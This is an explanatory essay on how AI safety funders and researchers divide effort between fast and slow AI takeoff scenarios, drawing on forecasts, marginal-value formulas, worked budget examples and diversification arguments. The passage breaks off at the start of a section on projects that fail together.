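# How the AI safety field divides its effort across takeoff scenarios

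## Takeoff speed and the AI safety field

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including harm that could result from people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. In this field, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A *fast takeoff* lasts days to months and leaves little time for new projects, laws or institutions. A *slow takeoff* lasts years to decades, so society can see the change and respond. Nobody knows which, if either, will happen.

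Funders, research organizations, policy advocates and individual researchers have to divide their effort before they know how fast takeoff will be, and some safety work is useful only at one speed. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate is useless in a six-week takeoff if negotiations start only when takeoff does. A company's plan for locking down its data centers within a day would be very useful in a six-week takeoff, but much less so if governments have a decade to act. Other work, such as protecting AI models against theft, keeps much of its value either way.

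### Where the clock starts and stops

Any figure for the length of a takeoff depends on the takeoff's start and end points, and forecasters choose different ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, measured from the first AI of near-human level. Their end point was either AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The ranges above for fast and slow takeoff are theirs. The two end points could be years apart, since companies and governments may be slow to use what AI can already do.

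Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff speed for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measured it as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do 100% of them. In 2023 Davidson gave roughly even odds that this would take less than three years. The odds fell to about 30% when Davidson counted tasks in AI research instead of the whole economy, with the same beliefs about the technology. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the period measured by research tasks starts earlier, when progress is still slower.

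The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff from a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The end point is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, also uses a later end point, superintelligence, meaning an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), his median estimates from Automated Coder were about 1.25 years to top-expert-dominating AI and two years to superintelligence.

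These measures barely overlap, because Davidson's measure and the AI Futures Project's main measure both end at about the point where Cotton-Barratt and Ord's begins. Someone who expects a three-year takeoff on Davidson's measure may still expect the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take a few months, and Davidson estimated that this step would probably take less than a year.

Readers can also misjudge the length of a takeoff by subtracting one median forecast date from another. Lifland's median arrival dates for Automated Coder and top-expert AI are three years apart, but the median time between the two arrivals is only 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that in three equally likely cases Automated Coder arrives after 1, 5 or 7 years, and top-expert AI follows 1, 10 or 1 years later, respectively. Top-expert AI then arrives after 2, 15 or 8 years. The median arrival dates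 are year 5 and year 8, three years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

### Speed, continuity and timelines

A *discontinuous takeoff* includes a sudden jump in capability, out of line with the earlier trend. Continuous progress can also be very fast. A quantity that doubles every month, with no jump, grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Yet writers often equate discontinuous takeoff with fast takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes slow takeoff as continuous and observable progress, and fast takeoff as discontinuous gains. Astral Codex Ten noted that a "slow" takeoff can even reach each level of ability sooner than a "fast" one, because a gradual curve can lie above a sudden one at every point.

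As long as progress is continuous, even if it is very fast, tests on this month's model are some guide to next month's. A sudden jump could make earlier tests useless as a guide, even if the rest of the takeoff lasts many years.

*Timelines* are beliefs about when a given level of AI will arrive, not about how quickly AI will improve afterwards. Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who worry little about AI often expect human-level AI very soon but a very slow takeoff. They may agree with the most alarmed forecasters about the next two years but disagree about the following ten. The grid below gives one kind of work that suits each combination of timeline and takeoff speed.

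| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | Monitoring and containment that AI companies can apply to their present models | Studying powerful systems as they appear, and writing rules in response to what they do |
| **Long timelines** | Theory and methods that could apply to AI quite unlike today's, finished before takeoff begins | Training new researchers, and building regulators and international agreements |

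The columns differ for a reason that Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study the kind of AI that poses the danger, and public concern could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work. Work that depends on access to that AI or on the extra labor can therefore wait. In a fast takeoff, the world has to rely mostly on what exists when takeoff starts. The rows differ in how much people can prepare before then. A doctoral program that begins producing researchers in 2032 helps little if takeoff happens in 2028.

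The two axes may be correlated, but people disagree about the direction. Cotra thought that someone who expects a slow takeoff should probably also expect a later start, presumably because the same obstacles delay both. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because a long wait lets unused computing power build up for the first capable system to use. Both could be right, since Cotra was addressing what a forecaster should believe and Altman was addressing what happens if companies hurry or hold back.

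### The feedback loop in AI research

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can speed up AI research. Researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research goes faster and produces better AI, which can take over still more of them. Several things could slow this loop. Tasks that only humans can do increasingly limit the speed of research. Experiments need computing power ("compute"), and a thousand AI researchers may have to wait for the same chips. Better methods are of limited use until a company has trained a new model with them, which takes time. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely. More compute also requires chip factories and power plants. Planned Obsolescence describes a slower view, in which the loop becomes strong only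 once AI and robots automate that physical supply chain as well.

Whether the loop can sustain itself is partly a question of arithmetic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. The model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Each has a rate of return:

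- efficiency return = λη / β
- capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in AI technology, and μ is the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ falls as parallel researchers duplicate more of one another's work. σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. A return above 1 means that a doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than enough progress to supply the next doubling.

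For progress to keep accelerating, the returns to capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. Greater efficiency alone is limited by the tasks that AI still cannot do, while greater capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly over more tasks. From data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimated a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold, and acceleration was sustained in 49% of simulations. This happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

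The model behind the 49% covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for training and experiments, and a shortage of either could stop an acceleration that the model allows. But takeoff could be quick even if the loop fails this test, because in reality companies keep buying chips.

### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed current takeoff forecasts. Its forecasters' median estimates for the time from Automated Coder to top-expert AI range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The medians don't fit well under either "months" or "years". Although the group is known for warning of rapid change, every one of these forecasters gives at least a 10% chance that this stretch alone will take more than three and a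 half years. For the longer stretch to superintelligence, Lifland's 80th percentile in the AXRP interview was about ten years.

These numbers reflect both modeling and personal judgment. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the group's model might leave out steps that have to happen in sequence, and so gave a 25% chance that takeoff must take at least six months. Halstead also cut down the very long takeoffs, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. Lifland shortened the model's takeoffs for much the same reason.

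All of these forecasts are conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that it forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Part of the AI safety field is working to bring about such a slowdown, so a funder who reads the medians as unconditional predictions is assuming that this part of the field will fail.

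Forecasts of the starting date have since moved sharply. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, the most bullish member of the group had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The update concerns timelines and bears less directly on takeoff speed. The acceleration is evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but it does not settle how strong the loop will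 become.

Some others have moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a well-known case for gradual takeoff in 2018. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also noted that many skeptics remain.

Slower views differ in degree. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks almost instantly and humans do the rest, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so 50% automation doubles its speed and 99% automation multiplies it by 100. The median simulation reaches 99% in late 2032. The note describes this as a slower view of timelines. It does not cover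 takeoff because it does not model "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and superhuman taste could make progress even faster. The note also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.

Even the slow takeoff that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence is dramatic by ordinary standards. In it, the world goes from automated science to unrecognizable technology within years, compared with months or less in the fast view. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI that automates science would make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down. Dividing effort between fast and slow takeoff leaves out this third view, and if it is right, much of the money would have been better spent on something else.

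### Who makes up the field

Four kinds of institution do or fund most AI safety work. Philanthropic funders give grants, and the best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Nonprofits such as METR, the AI Futures Project and GovAI do research, forecasting and advocacy, often with those grants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, have their own safety teams. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and advise ministers. University researchers and independent writers also contribute.

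These parties have different resources, only some of which can be redirected. A foundation can shift next year's grants from treaty research to emergency planning. A company team has access to unreleased models and a share of the company's chips, which outside funding cannot easily replace. That share may be small. According to Gan, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. The team also has to deal with whatever its employer plans to release next. A government institute has legal standing and a mandate that ministers can change.

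The field's projects add up to a portfolio divided between fast and slow takeoff, but nobody chose that division or can rebalance it. Each party controls only its own share and sees the rest imperfectly. The division can therefore end up wrong even when everyone agrees on what it should be. Suppose ten funders with equal budgets all think an even split would be best. Five have already committed their budgets, three to slow takeoff and two to fast. The other five decide separately, and each sees that fast takeoff is behind and gives to it. The field ends up with seven budgets on fast takeoff and three on slow. To do better, each of the five would have to know what the other four were about to do.

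## Weighing each scenario by probability and marginal value

The standard way to judge how a field divides its effort is to compare expected values. A scenario's *leverage* is the good that one more unit of money or work aimed at it does if the scenario occurs. Multiplying leverage by the scenario's probability gives the expected value of that unit. If this product is higher for fast takeoff than for slow, a funder does more good on average by moving a unit from slow to fast. Leverage usually falls as effort increases, because people take the best opportunities first, so each move brings the two products closer together, and the funder should stop when they are equal.

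Work on an unlikely scenario can be the better use of money. If fast takeoff has a 20% chance and slow takeoff has 80%, the next dollar should go to work on fast takeoff whenever leverage is more than four times as high there. Danger alone doesn't raise leverage, though. If a fast takeoff would end in disaster whatever anyone did beforehand, leverage there is zero, and the money should go elsewhere.

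### The rule for logarithmic returns

To turn this into a budget, a funder has to know how quickly leverage falls. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Let *p* be the probability of a scenario and *v* its stakes, meaning how much success there would be worth. Let *x* be the funder's own effort, and *b* the effort that everyone else will have supplied by the time the world needs the result. Apart from constants, the expected value of the effort is p·v·ln(b + x). The value of the next unit is the slope of that curve:

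p·v / (b + x)

Effort is balanced when this quantity is the same in every scenario. Put differently, everyone's combined effort in a scenario should be proportional to p·v. For two scenarios with equal stakes and a budget of B, the funder's spending on fast takeoff should be

x(fast) = p(fast) × (B + b(fast) + b(slow)) − b(fast)

If the result is below zero, fast takeoff gets nothing, and if it is above B, fast takeoff gets the whole budget. Because *b* includes future work, a funder who sets *b* to today's spending will overestimate leverage in a slow takeoff, where most of the work may not have started yet.

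*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives an argument for assuming that returns to effort are logarithmic. It considers a problem that yields no benefit until total effort reaches some threshold, and is then completely solved. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 units, and each of the four tenfold ranges is equally likely to contain it. Going from 10 units to 100 then adds a 25% chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. In general, if L and U are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success after *z* units is ln(z/L) / ln(U/L), and the next unit adds 1 / (z × ln(U/L)). With these numbers, the next unit adds 0.54 percentage points when the total is 20 and 0.11 points when it is 100. An all-or-nothing problem therefore has smoothly diminishing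 returns in expectation, as long as its difficulty is uncertain enough. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this was that no tenfold range should hold more than about 30% of the probability.

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the result to whole fields. If a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones, returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit. A simple model, in which researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, fit this pattern only approximately. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of work would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, but in the model it was worth about a quarter as much. The approximation is worse near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails when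 one discovery is worth far more than all the others. This could be true of AI safety if a single method of controlling superhuman AI turned out to matter more than everything else.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a funder has 100 units to spend and the stakes are equal in both scenarios. Suppose also that others will supply 20 units of useful work if takeoff is fast and 100 if it is slow.

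If fast takeoff has a 30% chance, it should get 30% of everyone's combined 220 units, or 66. Others supply 20 of those, so the funder gives 46 to fast takeoff and its remaining 54 to slow. If the chance is 10%, the target is 22 units and the funder adds only 2. The split changes a lot if others would supply 400 units in a slow takeoff instead of 100.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Units to fast takeoff if others supply 100 in the slow scenario | Units to fast takeoff if others supply 400 in the slow scenario |
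|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |

In the top right cell the formula gives 136, more than the funder has, so the whole budget goes to fast takeoff.

Within this table, the probability of a fast takeoff and the size of others' effort change the result by similar amounts. Others' effort is much harder to estimate. Two reasonable people might put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% and 30%, a factor of three apart, but their guesses about how much work others would do in a slow takeoff could differ by a factor of a hundred. If others would supply 2,000 units, the whole budget should go to fast takeoff at any probability above 6%. The answer therefore depends mostly on a guess about how many people will work on the problem later. If success in a fast takeoff were worth twice as much as success in a slow one, the 46 units would become about 82.

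Small errors in the split matter little. When the best choice is to give 46 units to fast takeoff, an even split achieves more than 99% of the possible gain, while spending everything on fast takeoff achieves 81% and spending everything on slow takeoff achieves 73%. Larger errors about others' effort lose more. If a funder gives 46 units to fast takeoff because it expects others to supply 100 in a slow takeoff, but they would supply 400, it still achieves 83% of the possible gain. Giving everything to slow takeoff in that case would achieve only 29%.

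### The argument for assuming a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached a similar conclusion in August 2014 without a formula. Their argument has five premises:

1. Safety work done before takeoff is partly guesswork, because researchers don't yet know what form the dangerous AI will take.
2. In a slow takeoff, later researchers could adapt to the AI they see, which might make their work several times more valuable.
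3. Public support in a slow takeoff, perhaps greater than that for work on climate change, might multiply the amount of safety work by hundreds.
4. A fast takeoff would see much less safety work in total.
5. An extra unit of work does more good when it joins a small total than when it joins a large one.

They concluded that technical safety research done today should generally assume a fast takeoff, even though they thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well. They described such work as a hedge against the worse case.

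The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which predicts what people not yet involved will do. The existing community is unlikely to become hundreds of times larger on its own. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. The rest of the growth would have to come from governments, companies and the public, and their effort would have to go to the right problems. If total effort rose 300-fold but 1% of it dealt with the risk of losing control of AI, the useful effort would only triple.

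Premise 1 also applies to fast takeoff, because early research may be poorly suited to the eventual AI at either speed. But a slow takeoff gives people time to redo the research.

The argument also weakens as people act on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that the AI safety community was already focusing on fast takeoff in 2014, and they approved of this. But each project that follows their advice makes the fast scenario less neglected. In the worked example with a 30% chance of fast takeoff, if others put 60 units into that scenario instead of 20, the amount the funder should add would fall from 46 units to 18.

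Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on a similar argument about timelines. The comparison was between human-level AI arriving within 20 years and AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, was the product of three ratios:

- how likely early AI is compared with later AI
- how relevant today's work would be in each case
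- how much total work the later problem would receive compared with the early one

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much, even though early AI seemed far less likely.

That calculation treats others' effort as fixed. Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, in which work today attracts more people and the total keeps growing exponentially. Adding 1% to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the problem arrives, so only the probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem matter. The median estimate was that the early problem had received a third as much work as the later one. The result was 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66,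 which favored work on later AI.

The same reversal could happen with takeoff speed. A technical paper written for a slow takeoff might make little difference among hundreds of later papers, but a project that trains the people who will write those papers, or persuades a government to fund their work, could make a large difference. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice applies most strongly to research that solves part of a problem directly.

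### When the work can change the speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their advice to direct technical work. They warned that people choosing a broader strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices might affect whether one happens. A slow takeoff seemed much better to them, so they also wanted people to push towards it wherever they could.

Let V(fast) and V(slow) be the expected value of the future at each speed. For a small change in policy, the total effect is approximately

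p × (change in V(fast)) + (1 − p) × (change in V(slow)) + (change in p) × (V(fast) − V(slow))

where *p* is the chance of a fast takeoff. A planner who simply assumes a fast takeoff looks at the change in V(fast) and ignores the rest, including the benefit of making a slow takeoff more likely.

Neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain, would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, so it looks bad to anyone who assumes a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also find it hard to improve itself, which makes a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose AI with a clear design has a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, and the chance of a good outcome is 30% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 46%. Suppose neuromorphic AI has only a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, but its chance of a good outcome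 is lower at both speeds, at 20% in a fast takeoff and 65% in a slow one. Its overall chance of a good outcome is about 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a design can be worse at both speeds and still be the better choice.

The same mistake can affect what researchers say in public. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it. A funder that plans only for a fast takeoff would also see no point in paying for efforts to slow AI development. The worked example has the same limit, since it takes the probability as given and covers only projects that don't change it.

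### How difficulty changes the answer

In February 2017 a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post asked whether the post's argument depended on how optimistic one was about each scenario. The reader referred to a curve of success against effort, presumably S-shaped. On such a curve, extra work achieves little when failure or success is nearly certain, and most in between. If fast takeoffs are close to hopeless and slow ones could go either way, the small amount of work done in a fast takeoff is no reason to add more.

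The respondent agreed that this called for an adjustment but thought it should be small, because no existing argument about the problem's difficulty seemed robust. The respondent also pointed out that such a curve was plausible if its effort axis was logarithmic. Each step to the right on that axis takes more work than the last, so an extra unit of work can do more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle, where the curve looks steepest.

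A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 units of effort give a 50% chance of success in either scenario, and others supply 20 units in a fast takeoff and 100 in a slow one, as before. Let the chance of success after *z* units be zᵏ / (zᵏ + 100ᵏ), where a higher *k* means more certainty about the difficulty.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of difficulty that holds 80% of the probability | 11 to 900 units | 58 to 173 units |
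| Gain from the next unit in a fast takeoff | 0.69 percentage points | 0.03 points |
| Gain from the next unit in a slow takeoff | 0.25 points | 1.0 point |

Leverage is nearly three times as high in the fast scenario as in the slow one when difficulty is highly uncertain, but about 30 times as high in the slow scenario when the uncertainty is moderate. For someone who is confident that 20 units are nowhere near enough, the small number of people working on fast takeoff is not reason enough alone to follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice.

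Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, described two opposite ways to respond when it is hard to choose between timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may find that most of the danger comes from unusually early AI, and should work on that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may find most of the remaining hope in worlds where AI comes later, and should work on those. Card players call this second approach "playing to your outs", or planning for the draws that can still win the game. Delaney thought the reasons to focus on shorter timelines were a bit stronger on balance, and suggested planning for dates around the 30th percentile of one's forecast.

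### Problems that reward only a full solution

In a *clustered value problem*, nearly all the benefit comes when the last piece of work is finished. The essay *Against neglectedness*, a critique of how the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours compares causes, gives examples such as eliminating an infectious disease and developing AI that is reliably friendly to humans. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every unit of that work is equally necessary. Early units are then worth no more than later ones, so the usual reason for favoring neglected problems doesn't apply.

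When the amount needed for success is known, the marginal rule can fail badly. Suppose the funder from the earlier example has 100 units, the chance of fast takeoff is 30%, and success at either speed takes exactly 100 units. Others will supply all 100 in a slow takeoff but only 20 in a fast one, so the funder should spend 80 units on fast takeoff. If success takes 115 units instead, fast takeoff needs 95 more and slow takeoff needs 15 more, and the funder can't cover both. Slow takeoff is likelier, so it gets its 15 units and fast takeoff gets nothing. A 15% increase in difficulty has cut spending on fast takeoff from 80 units to zero. In cases like this, a funder has to compare complete projects, because one more unit achieves nothing unless it completes the total.

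The objection is much weaker when the threshold is unknown, because Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns started from problems of this kind. It probably matters little for basic research on controlling superhuman AI, where nobody knows how much work is required, but it matters more for concrete preparations. For example, an emergency agreement to halt training may be worthless until every leading developer has signed. A funder can estimate what the last signature would cost, and should pay for either the whole campaign or none of it.

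Some other work has no diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the example of a pile of trash in a yard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed. In AI safety, routine security checks at a fixed price per data center might be similar. If returns are proportional to effort in both scenarios, others' spending doesn't affect the choice, and the whole budget should go to the scenario where probability times benefit per dollar is higher.

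### Forethought's estimates

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate leverage is a January 2026 note by MacAskill and Taylor for the research organization Forethought. They considered three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They set aside how likely each date was and asked under which one effort would do the most good. The note is about timelines and covers takeoff speed only through the assumption that later AI would probably mean a slower takeoff.

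They separated two ways of helping. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance that AI takes over, multiplied by the value of the future if it doesn't. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and a future without takeover is worth 0.2, on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.002. Raising the value of the future by 0.01, for example by making a coup less likely, is worth 0.008.

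Simple comparisons of risk leave out that preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes permanent control or a great-power war follows. MacAskill and Taylor therefore each estimated the chance of avoiding each of several other failures at each date, assuming no AI takeover, and multiplied these chances to get the value of the future. Each cell below gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

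| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

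The two disagree by a factor of about four on how good the future is likely to be, but both rate 2035 highest. They concluded that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on the medium timeline (2035) than on the short one, and 55 to 90% more than on the long one (2045). Early AI leaves less time to prevent a few people from seizing power, while late AI gives China and other authoritarian governments more influence. The 90% figure is too high because Taylor's estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which lowers Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

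By these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet this condition. They advised funders, however, to focus closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, there will be a shortage of people who can use the money, and new projects will have little time to grow. By 2035 more organizations could absorb large grants. A slower takeoff might also allow a long period in which funders could buy the labor of human-level AI researchers under human control. For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favored longer timelines, such as 2045, mainly because they thought the world would be more likely to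 avoid AI takeover with more time to prepare.

A scenario's leverage depends on what a person or organization has to offer, so the marginal rule has to be applied separately to money and skilled labor. Each result then has to be multiplied by the scenario's probability. A funder who thinks takeoff is three times as likely in 2027 as in 2035 should still favor the 2027 scenario if leverage is only 50% higher in 2035.

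MacAskill and Taylor gave two reasons to expect a slower takeoff on longer timelines. First, AI will probably automate software improvements before chip design and chip production, so an early takeoff would be driven mainly by software, the fastest of the three feedback loops. Second, whatever makes advances in AI hard would both delay the takeoff and slow it down, which is similar to what Ajeya Cotra thought. Both arguments are reasonable, but Sam Altman has argued that waiting lets unused computing power build up, which would make a later takeoff faster.

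Even if the correlation is right, the table doesn't show how much leverage there is in fast and slow takeoffs, because its estimates combine the separate effects of date and speed. China has more influence if takeoff comes later, and the time available to react to a coup depends on how fast takeoff is. The table also doesn't cover an early but slow takeoff or a late but fast one.

### Invented inputs

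The people who made these estimates acknowledge that most of them are guesses. Most of the estimated advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor called the estimates in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the row on reflection. Forethought's note also says that the same exercise on a different day could easily have made short timelines look best. MacAskill and Taylor thought the figures were less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

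The estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 varied even more. The ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, the ratio of relevance from 0.5 to 3, and the ratio of probabilities from 0.17 to 1.7. Multiplying the lowest answers together makes work on early AI worth about an eighth as much as work on later AI, while multiplying the highest makes it worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and only weakly recommended doing more work on early AI. The estimates are also out of date, since the median probability ratio made AI before 2035 less than a quarter as likely as AI in the following 50 years, which few forecasters would accept today.

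A funder can still use a range of guesses by averaging the value of the next unit of work across them, rather than averaging the guesses themselves. Suppose the chance of fast takeoff is 30% and others are equally likely to supply 100 or 400 units in a slow one. Putting the average, 250, into the formula gives 91 units to fast takeoff. That is too many, because slow-takeoff work gains more value if others supply only 100 than it loses if they supply 400. Averaging the value instead gives about 67 units to fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about the 2015 model, where the right quantity to use is the expected value of one divided by total resources. People who are unsure whether society will respond to a slow takeoff should therefore put less into fast takeoff than their average forecast suggests.

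The formula needs a figure for how much others are doing in each scenario, and even current effort is hard to estimate. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 argument, recommended in *Broad timelines* (2026) that governments and academics do more to prepare for early AI. He thought people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against early AI and might even be betting on it, but he was unsure because the full range of projects is hard to see. One commenter objected that much of the research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) implicitly assumes long timelines. Another thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because that work transfers well if AI comes later. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favored a balanced portfolio. This debate is about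 timelines, but the same difficulty arises with takeoff speed.

### Counting neglectedness twice

The term b + x in the formula already accounts for neglectedness. If others do a fifth as much work on fast takeoff as on another scenario, the first unit of work on fast takeoff has five times the leverage, other things being equal. A funder who estimates leverage this way and then adds a bonus for neglectedness counts it twice. In the worked example with a 10% chance of fast takeoff, dividing by b + x twice would raise fast takeoff's share from 2 units to 35.

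This mistake is easy to make with informal lists of reasons. People in effective altruism often score causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). Robert Wiblin argued in 2016 that the boundaries between these are vague enough to cause double counting, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability*. The commenter on *Broad timelines* who favored short timelines cited both neglectedness and higher risk. These reasons partly overlap, because some of the extra risk comes from less safety work having been done by then. But a faster takeoff would also leave less time to react, however much work had been done before. Forethought's note similarly lists lower risk and greater spending by others as separate reasons to expect fewer good opportunities on longer timelines, although greater spending is one of its reasons for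 expecting lower risk.

A funder can avoid the problem by directly estimating how much a particular grant, say another million dollars, would reduce the risk in a fast takeoff, given everything others will have done. That estimate already accounts for neglectedness, so the funder only has to multiply it by the probability of a fast takeoff.

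## What makes a set of projects diversified across takeoff scenarios

A set of projects is diversified across takeoff scenarios if it includes work that could succeed in each of them. A funder could support ten teams in ten countries, some running experiments and others advising ministers, and still lack this kind of diversification if every team needs a slow takeoff to finish its work.

Suppose fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and each project has a 40% chance of success in the scenario it is designed for and none in the other. Suppose also that projects for the same scenario succeed or fail independently. A funder can afford either two fast-takeoff projects or one project for each speed. Both choices produce 0.4 successes on average, but the chance of at least one success is 32% with two fast-takeoff projects and 40% with one of each. The averages match because two fast-takeoff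 projects have an 8% chance of both succeeding, while projects for different scenarios cannot both succeed. With ten projects, the chance of at least one success is just under 50% if all are for fast takeoff and 92% if there are five for each speed.

The higher chance of at least one success matters only if a second success is worth less than the first. If the first is worth 1 and the second is worth *s*, two fast-takeoff projects are worth 0.32 + 0.08*s* and one of each is worth 0.4. These values are equal when *s* is 1. If either project alone would solve the whole problem, *s* is zero and one of each is worth 25% more. If the projects strengthen each other, as a test for dangerous models and a procedure for shutting them down might, *s* can exceed 1, and two projects for the same scenario are then worth more.

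The case for mixing is also weaker when the scenarios aren't equally likely. Even when *s* is zero, the funder should put both projects on fast takeoff if its probability is above 62.5%. When *s* is one half, the cutoff falls to about 56%.

### Projects that fail together

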